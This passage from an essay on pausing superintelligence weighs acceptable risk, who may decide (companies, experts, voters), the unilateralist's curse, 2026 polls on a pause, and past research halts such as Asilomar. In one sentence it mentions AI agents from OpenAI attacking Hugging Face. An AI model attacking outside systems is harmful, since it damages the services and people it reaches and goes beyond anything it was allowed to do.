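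A fairer example has serious losses on both sides. A ship with 100 passengers lies at anchor behind a reef at night. Ten are ill and will die unless they reach a hospital before morning. The ship can pass the reef safely in daylight, but that will be too late for them. If the captain sails now, all ten will live if the ship gets through, but everyone will drown if it hits the reef.

If she waits, ten people die. If the chance of hitting the reef is 5%, sailing kills five people on average. Whether she may sail depends on the moral view she takes.

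| How the captain decides | Highest risk at which she may sail |
|---|---|
| She follows the strongest individual claim | 50% |
| She minimises the average number of deaths | 10% |
| She does what passengers would have agreed to before anyone fell ill | 10% |
| She counts drowning a healthy passenger as ten times worse than letting a sick one die | About 1% |
| She sails only if every passenger's chances improve | No risk at all |
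| She holds a vote, and people vote for their own survival | No risk at all |

Sailing gives each sick passenger a good chance of survival instead of certain death, but exposes each healthy one to a new danger. If the captain compares people one at a time, the sick have the stronger claim until the risk reaches 50%. At 40% she would still sail, and would kill 40 people on average to avoid ten deaths. Before anyone fell ill, each passenger had a 10% chance of being among the ten, so all of them would have accepted a risk of up to 10%. But once the healthy know they are healthy, they gain nothing by sailing, and they would win a vote by 90 to 10. Some healthy passengers might still vote to sail for the sake of a sick wife or friend.

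Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a storm will sink the ship if it stays where it is, and sailing at once would avoid the storm. If the chance of hitting the reef is only 1%, sailing improves everybody's chances, and the captain may sail under any of these views. Bostrom's point about existing dangers is most persuasive in a case like this, but the comparison holds only if a launch would remove more danger than it creates, for healthy people as well as sick ones.

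Two of the crew might instead volunteer to take the sick ashore in a lifeboat. If the lifeboat has a 30% chance of sinking, 3.6 of the twelve people in it die on average, which is fewer than if the whole ship sails at 5%, and everyone in it has chosen to go. Narrow medical AI might be like this lifeboat. If the lifeboat had a 60% chance of sinking, 7.2 would die on average, which is more than if the ship sails. A captain who only counted deaths would then sail the ship, but one who cared enough about consent would still send the lifeboat.

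### Who has the authority

The captain knows the odds, but nobody knows them for AI. Her passengers also accepted her authority when they boarded, whereas several groups claim the right to decide about AI.

AI companies can say in their defence that they understand their systems best and that somebody has to make decisions about them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines this defence for the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It grants that Anthropic decides thoughtfully and openly, but argues that openness does not amount to democratic authorisation. It also notes that Anthropic's researchers have trained a model on principles that members of the public helped to write. That shows a company can consult people about a chatbot's conduct, but it is much less clear how a company would get the public's permission to build superintelligence.

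Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that companies that profit from selling their products should not alone decide how much risk society accepts. She welcomes Amodei's call to slow down but would prefer the government to lead it, partly because people would trust it more. Leading companies that agreed to limit their output might also break American competition law. A single company can stop its own research without permission, but it needs public authority to endanger people or to make its rivals stop.

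Companies also say that if they held back, someone less careful would go ahead. Grace tests this argument with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, worth ten units. If they survive and only one has built, that player takes the other's ten units. The average results are:

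| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player should build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back. The excuse is therefore sound within limits, but it is also a strong reason to seek an agreement, since neither player would gain by breaking it. If the chance of disaster were below 45% and the stakes were the same, a player would want to build even if the other held back, and the game would become an ordinary arms race. Grace made up the numbers, and set the harm of losing everything no higher than the benefit of doubling one's possessions. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than that should be willing to hold back at far lower risks.

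Experts have a different kind of claim to authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could govern people legitimately, summarises the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand the authority's reasoning, but they should be able to judge its record. Patients can trust heart surgeons because the outcomes of thousands of earlier operations are known, but nobody has a record of launching superintelligences safely.

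Experts also can't settle how much danger is acceptable just by estimating it. During the Second World War, three physicists studied whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. As Häggström recounts, they found it very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead, and they turned out to be right. Being qualified to estimate the chance of disaster gave them no special standing to decide whether two billion other people should face it.

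*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the same point about rule by experts. Knowledge isn't enough to make their rule legitimate, because legitimacy depends on people granting authority conditionally, as voters do when they can remove a government. Not all experts want this power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to both developers and public bodies such as governments and regulators.

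Voters have the best claim to decide within a country. One argument is that democratic institutions treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. The political theorist Hélène Landemore adds that a group of people who think differently from one another can make better decisions than the most able individuals. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it, but he wrote in 2025 that no such elections existed. A vote can also go wrong, as in the ship example, if a healthy majority outvotes the sick minority with the most to lose from a delay without giving them much thought. That is a reason to pair any vote for a pause with help for the sick.

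National elections also leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and the United States and China together account for about a fifth. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in either country, though a catastrophe would kill him and a pause might delay his medicine. This objection applies equally to a ban and to a government's decision to let its companies continue, since that decision exposes foreigners to the risk. States commonly claim a right to protect their citizens from dangers that start abroad. If that right covers a recklessly run reactor near the border, it could cover a recklessly run AI project, though the state would need good evidence that the project was dangerous.

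Future people can't vote. Extinction would be far worse for them than a short delay, unless one takes a person-affecting view. Children who are already alive are a clearer case. They make up more than a quarter of the world's population, can't vote in national elections in most countries, and would live longest with the result. Parents usually speak for their children, but on this question a dying parent may have more reason to hurry than her children do.

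One way to include all these people is to give everyone affected by a decision a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas to apply this principle to systems that influence loans and university admissions. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so on this principle everyone should have a say in whether companies build it and in whether governments stop them.

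People can have a say in a decision without each having a veto. Giving everyone a veto would block large projects, as Häggström notes, and it would also block a large pause. On the ship, the sick would veto waiting and the healthy would veto sailing, but the ship has to do one or the other. Requiring unanimity favours whatever happens when people disagree. That is development if companies may build until everyone agrees to stop, and a pause if they may build only once everyone agrees. Each side can therefore demand unanimous consent for the other's option by treating its own as the default.

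In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks only for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote, but a majority rule would at least give a farmer in Malawi the same weight as a shareholder in California. It would be fairest to require the same consent for a worldwide ban meant to last for decades. A short emergency pause is easier to defend without a vote, because it gives people time to hold one.

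### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who each decided alone would take too many risks, even if they all cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person underestimating the danger for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland.

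Suppose five companies can each take a step that would in fact be harmful, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. With ten companies it is 89%. In general, if *N* actors each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is

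1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This can happen even if none of the companies is reckless, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Economists know a similar problem from auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner of an auction may have paid too much. If bidders independently guess what a painting is worth, the highest guess usually wins, and it is probably too high.

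The 67% figure holds only if the companies' mistakes are independent. AI companies use similar methods and read the same research, so they may well be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would fall to 20%. Commercial pressure makes mistakes more likely. If it raised each company's chance of a wrong judgement to 30%, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 83%.

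A company that understands the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor ask what it would mean if nobody else wanted to proceed. Suppose a step is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each of the five companies judges it correctly 80% of the time. If one company thinks the step is safe and the other four think it is harmful, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is harmful. The company that thinks it is safe should therefore hold back, however convincing its own analysis seems.

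Few people reason like this about their own projects, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose simpler rules. Actors could obey existing laws that stop people from acting alone, or vote and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five companies each independently have a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 67% chance that at least one is wrong, but only about a 6% chance that a majority is. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk to 20%.

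Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also arises when any one actor can block something, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. Suppose a pause can end only when five governments all agree, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe project to be dangerous. The chance that at least one of them will block the project is then 67%. A government that is alone in objecting has the same reason to doubt its judgement as a company that is alone in wanting to proceed.

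How badly the unilateralist's curse affects a pause depends on who can impose one. A single company that stops its own work out of excessive caution doesn't stop its competitors, whereas one that goes too far could harm the entire world. But a country that controlled an essential part of the chip supply could hold everyone back, and so could any member of a treaty that required unanimous agreement to end a pause. If a treaty took effect only once every major power had ratified it, a single power could also prevent a good pause from starting. Majority decisions reduce all of these errors. There is still a case for requiring more than a simple majority to approve the most dangerous projects, because governments can reconsider a wrongly blocked project the following year.

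Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The simplest electorate is everyone capable of taking the step, but the paper gives two objections. If two of three capable actors favour a project and almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful, a vote among the three seems unfair. The vote would also be skewed, because some people may have lost the ability to take the step after deciding it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among today's frontier AI companies would leave out researchers who refused to join one for fear of what it might build. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result.

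A serious objection to this deference is that much progress came from people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this argument and notes that the original paper concedes much of it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have made history go better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents showing that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, though a vote that included the public might have gone the other way.

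Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so a tendency to act alone may have helped by offsetting their deference. Excessive deference is a much smaller problem now that scientists win prizes for being first. A further reason to doubt the historical record as a guide to AI is that if a dissenter had ever caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

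## What the public and AI researchers say they would accept

Voters have never decided whether anyone may build superintelligence, or whether a government may stop it, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. Pollsters ran many of them in September 2026, when Sanders called for a pause, Amodei called for a slowdown, and several AI researchers warned publicly that their industry's work could kill everyone. The polls show considerable support in rich countries for a pause, but much less about what people would give up to get one.

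### Support for a pause

In a poll for Politico, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Public First ran the poll between September 13 and 15 in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Respondents chose between the view that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the view that work on more powerful models should continue because of the significant benefits.

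Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause barely passed half even in Britain, where it was highest, though Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes these results as a majority for a pause.

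Support was much higher when Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely American voters on the proposal from Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% favoured a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25% were against. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

Part of the gap between 48% and 68% comes from people who didn't take a side, who made up about 21% of Americans in the Politico poll but only 7% of voters in the Data for Progress poll. Without them, support was 61% and 73%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Politico offered a future with significant benefits as the alternative to a pause, while Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. That proposal combined two policies, so a voter who cared only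 about banning superintelligence had to accept the pause as well.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18, found that Americans want slower AI development but very few want to stop it completely. Most also think the United States has to develop AI faster than China. The country probably could not do both unless China slowed down too.

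AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults later that month. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. But people who think AI is moving too fast might want Amodei's mild version of pacing, a moratorium on data centers or no new policy at all.

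People agree most readily when a question mentions no drawback. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The question gave them little reason to say no. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach, but the wording may have raised that number, because few people would want to tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful.

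The Politico poll did ask about one real cost, falling behind other countries. Majorities in several of the six countries would accept it in return for a safer approach. But nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should keep its lead even if it had to take risks. On the pause itself, 44% of Trump voters were in favour and 40% were for continuing.

### What people hope for and fear

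A pause might delay the benefit that Americans most often hope AI will bring. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025, in which 48% picked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's as one of their top three hopes for AI and 23% picked making life easier. Many supporters of a pause presumably hope for cures too, but they may expect narrow AI to provide them, or may not have considered a delay. Support for a pause might be lower if the survey question mentioned later cures, and higher if it mentioned a 10% chance of extinction.

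Fewer people depend on the AI tools that already exist. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that more than half of those surveyed feared losing the ability to think for themselves. About one in five of this group said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about one in three of everyone else. Together, that is roughly a quarter of Americans, which fits the Stanford finding that a minority of users account for most of the value.

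Most Americans expect AI in general to do more harm than good. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% said this about its effect on their own daily lives (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% said AI's costs outweigh its benefits, and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). People are more hopeful about AI in science. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45% of Americans expected its use in science and technology to make life better for the average person, while 35% expected it to make life worse. However, 70% expected harmful surprises.

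People also view AI's effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on society. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At least 7% must therefore have given both answers. Their views resemble those of the parents who paid for a chatbot for their own child but would have preferred a ban for everyone.

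The number of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. It can be compared with three of the polls already described:

| Poll | Answer people gave | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and YouGov, November–December 2025 (The Decoder) | They fear a rogue AI destroying civilisation | 27% |
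| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Some of the differences may reflect real changes in opinion, since the polls span almost a year of alarming news. But the largest share comes from the question that was easiest to agree with. In the Anthropic survey, 64% feared job losses, while a rogue AI was the least common fear. Someone who supports a pause may therefore be thinking mainly about jobs.

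Many people don't seem to act on their fear of extinction. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, while about 2% did both. So only about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely considered AI a top issue. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Or many of them may not have meant "likely" very seriously. The poll took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so AI may matter more to voters now.

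### Whom people trust to decide

AI companies have little public support for deciding on their own. In the Anthropic survey, 15% of Americans trusted them to make the right decisions about how to build and deploy AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Politicians are not much more popular. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose some part of government, so voters seem to prefer government control but disagree about which part should exercise it. CBS News found that most people want companies and government to share the job.

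### The November elections

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that voters have already made clear they want a pause on AI development itself. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centers, and in New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte adopted the same idea and was re-elected. Krueger also cites polling in which 70% of Democrats wanted American AI companies to pause on their own until Congress acts. He isn't a neutral observer, since he founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI.

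The ballot measures are good evidence that people dislike data centers but weak evidence of their views on frontier models, because someone can vote against a data center to protect the water supply or keep electricity bills down. In another September poll, by the Associated Press, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centers and worried about those local effects, according to Common Dreams. Two governors' races don't show much either, because Hinojosa won in a year when Democrats did well across the country, and Ayotte might have won anyway.

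Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in November that AI had probably decided few contests apart from the ballot measures and some local races. This fits the small share of voters who had called AI a top issue in June. Krueger could still be right, since people can want something without choosing a candidate because of it. The September polls support a weaker version of his claim, that more Americans favour a pause than oppose one. But Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, whereas Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause, and CBS found very little support for stopping AI altogether.

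### People who build AI

People who build AI expect much more from it than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees in August 2026, and the firm Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults that month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The public's figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult polled another sample in September.

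The gap is as wide in what people expect for their own jobs. Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expect 28%. Among those who already use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of the public say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

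Anthropic's employees use the newest models every day, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to work there, and many employees would profit if the forecasts came true. If the employees are right, members of the public who support a pause underestimate the benefits it would delay. They may also underestimate how soon dangerous systems could arrive, so better information wouldn't necessarily make them less cautious.

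A Pew Research Center survey, summarised in WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, found that AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but many in both groups doubted that companies would behave responsibly. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Both groups thought current laws didn't go far enough.

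Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He spoke out in support of a colleague who had resigned in protest. Researchers who speak out are probably more worried than those who don't.

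In 2023, Grace and her colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 participants. One version of its question about AI risk asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

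Some researchers disliked the survey. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His objection is reasonable, since two people who both answer 5% may have different events in mind, and it also applies to the public polls.

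A newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. The paper's explanation is that unfamiliarity lowers people's estimates of the risk. The reverse is also possible, because someone who already thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to read about safety.

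These estimates don't measure how much risk the researchers would accept. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and keeps working on AI may believe that the benefits justify the risk, that her own work makes AI safer, or that others would go ahead without her.

### The highest acceptable risk

It would be more useful to know the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept in return for cures or wealth, or how many years they would wait to avoid it, but the results described here include neither figure. A vote on the website *Should we build ASI* comes close to measuring this. Visitors vote on a superintelligence with a 90% chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone extremely rich, and a 10% chance of killing every human being. But anyone can visit the site, so its voters can't be treated as representative of the public.

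The question also has limits that a better sample wouldn't remove. A yes or no answer shows only whether a person would accept 10%. Someone who votes no might accept 9%, or nothing at all. The only alternative it offers is not building the machine, though many people would presumably rather wait until it was safer.

A survey could solve both problems by copying the Stanford experiments, which offered different people different sums to give up AI. It would show each person a randomly chosen level of risk, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and a randomly chosen delay that would halve it. The share who accepted each offer would show how long the public would wait to reduce each level of risk. The survey would also test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk. The answers would still be rough, because people struggle to distinguish small probabilities and may react similarly to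 0.1% and 0.01%.

Separate results for the old and the sick would be especially valuable because, on Bostrom's assumptions, people who are likely to die soon should want faster AI development than healthy young people should. The polls loosely fit this pattern. Fox News found voters under 30 more likely to support a slower pace than voters aged 65 and over. In October, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and above. But the reason may be that young people are more worried about finding a first job.

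Regulators in other industries have set limits without directly asking the public for a number. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the American aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable for a member of the public if it is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

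The researchers' median estimate of 5% is far above these limits. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British level for an unacceptable risk. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, which might cure diseases, while a power station only makes electricity. But it is also too generous to AI, because even a terrible nuclear accident would leave most people alive.

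No such limit exists for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without one, companies can choose thresholds that nobody can verify while borrowing the language of established safety engineering. It cites Chauncey Starr's view that science alone can't determine how safe is safe enough, because the answer depends on what the public values. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests consulting the public as one way to find out.

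### Countries that expect more from AI

Opinion in the United States may not reflect opinion in the rest of the world. In 34 of 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

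Positive feelings about AI don't rule out support for a pause, since someone can like today's chatbots and fear their successors. But the six countries in the Politico poll are all rich and contain about 8% of the world's population. If people elsewhere expect more from AI, a global vote on a pause could be much closer than the poll suggests, or have the opposite result.

People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews from 159 countries, quotes an entrepreneur in Nigeria who has no savings and hopes to escape poverty with AI's help. Only people who already used Claude were interviewed, so the interviews can't show how common that hope is.

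People who use AI heavily don't always trust it. According to the computer scientist Andrew Lensen, quoted in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), New Zealanders are among the heaviest users of systems such as Claude and also among the most worried about AI. This is another reason not to treat the use of AI as tacit consent to its risks.

### From opinions to consent

An answer to a pollster falls well short of informed consent. Many people polled about AI have thought little about it, and some will have first considered a pause when the pollster mentioned one. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers try to fix this by bringing together a random sample of people, letting them hear both sides and question experts, and asking them the same questions before and after.

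*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard survey whose respondents also answered twice, but they had chosen to attend the event. Even beforehand, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, three times the AI researchers' figure. Any change in their views would be weak evidence of what a random sample would conclude.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues found that parents' support for banning AI for all students was 13 points higher in the group that had heard about its harm to learning. If one experiment on homework can change opinion that much, a fair account of both the risk of extinction and the cures a pause might delay could also change it a lot, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

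Even better-informed answers would not amount to consent from everyone. The 31% of Americans who want development to continue represent more than 80 million adults, and some of them may be hoping for a treatment that a pause would delay. The larger group who want a pause can't accept that delay on their behalf, and the people who want to continue can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. Those who want to continue are outnumbered in all six countries where Politico asked.

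## Earlier halts to research: who decided and what was lost

Scientists, city councils and governments have halted other kinds of research, though no country has put an AI pause to a vote. In most of those earlier halts, people other than those who called the halt bore most of the losses.

| What stopped | Who called the halt | Who faced the danger | Who bore the cost | How long it lasted | Known loss |
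|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | Eleven American scientists | Laboratory staff and the public | Biologists | Seven months, until a conference agreed on safety rules | Some months of research |
| Riskier gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | The city council | Staff and residents | Harvard and MIT biologists | Seven months, until the city passed its own rules | Some months of research |
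| Federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The US government | Potentially everyone | Virologists | Three years, until a review system replaced it | About 11 projects |
| Strep A vaccines, 1979 | The US drug regulator | People who received the vaccines | Future patients, mostly in poorer countries | 26 years, until the regulator dropped the rule | Anything from almost nothing to over a million lives |
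| Cloning babies, 1997 | Governments | The children | A few would-be parents | Still in force in many countries | Very little |
| Editing babies' genes, 2015 | Scientists, then governments | The children and their descendants | Some families with inherited diseases | Still in force in many countries | Probably little so far |
| Training Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Anthropic | Potentially everyone | Anthropic and its customers | At least six weeks | Not yet known |

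### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, called *recombinant DNA* once joined, so many laboratories could do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

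In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied.

Seven months later about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The scientists found it hard to agree, and it probably helped that lawyers at the meeting warned them they could be liable for accidents.

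The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1979. Patients seem to have lost very little from the halt itself. Human insulin, the first major drug made with the technique, went on sale in 1982. If the halt delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes spent seven more months on insulin from pigs and cattle, which worked for most of them.

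Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, came to think the halt had been a mistake. If so, it did little harm, and Berg's group couldn't have known in 1974 that the experiments would prove safe.

Senator Edward Kennedy thought it commendable that scientists had considered the consequences of their work, but he objected that they alone had imposed and lifted the halt. They had also set the agenda, which left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Although the halt protected the public, they had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable afterwards.

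### Cambridge asks for a say

People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, demanded a say in the decision in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately dangerous recombinant DNA experiments in an old, ant-infested building. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with the university for years, held public hearings in June and July, where scientists argued both sides to a packed room. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended it.

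The city also set up a review board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a man who ran a heating-oil business. The board spent months questioning experts, and in January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with some extra precautions. It wrote that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk. The council turned the board's advice into law in February. The law covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including those without federal money, which the NIH rules didn't reach.

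The outcome is good evidence against the assumption that ordinary people will always forbid a risk they don't understand. Those who decided were the ones in danger and had little to gain directly from the research, yet they allowed it after hearing the evidence. It is much weaker evidence about a worldwide risk, because a city can hold hearings for everyone who lives near a laboratory, and a resident who still objects can move away.

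The rules did seriously set back some researchers. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to work with the human insulin gene. The NIH rules required the strictest containment for this work, and the city of Cambridge had banned experiments that needed it. In 1978 the group went to a British military laboratory instead, but contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech, a young California company, had already made human insulin in bacteria. They built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply to them. Gilbert's group lost the race, but patients still got the drug because the rules allowed another way to make it.

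Any lasting damage to the city is hard to find. The biotechnology company Biogen moved into Cambridge in 1982, and the area around MIT later became one of the industry's main centres worldwide. Clear local rules may have helped, but having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more.

### Three years without money for dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters hoped that such experiments would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for about a year.

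In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue.

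Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who favoured restrictions, estimated that each year of such work in a single laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that no such accident should be expected for billions of years. A public vote could not have settled which estimate was right. The government used the halt to commission a long study of the risks and benefits. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing each proposed experiment.

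The halt initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, including five on MERS. Nobody has shown that stopping the other 11 delayed a vaccine or a drug. There may still have been a loss, because a basic discovery might contribute to a treatment decades later, and nobody can trace a discovery that never happened. Nobody can show that the halt prevented a pandemic, either. After it ended, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in May 2025.

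### Strep A vaccines and the cost of caution

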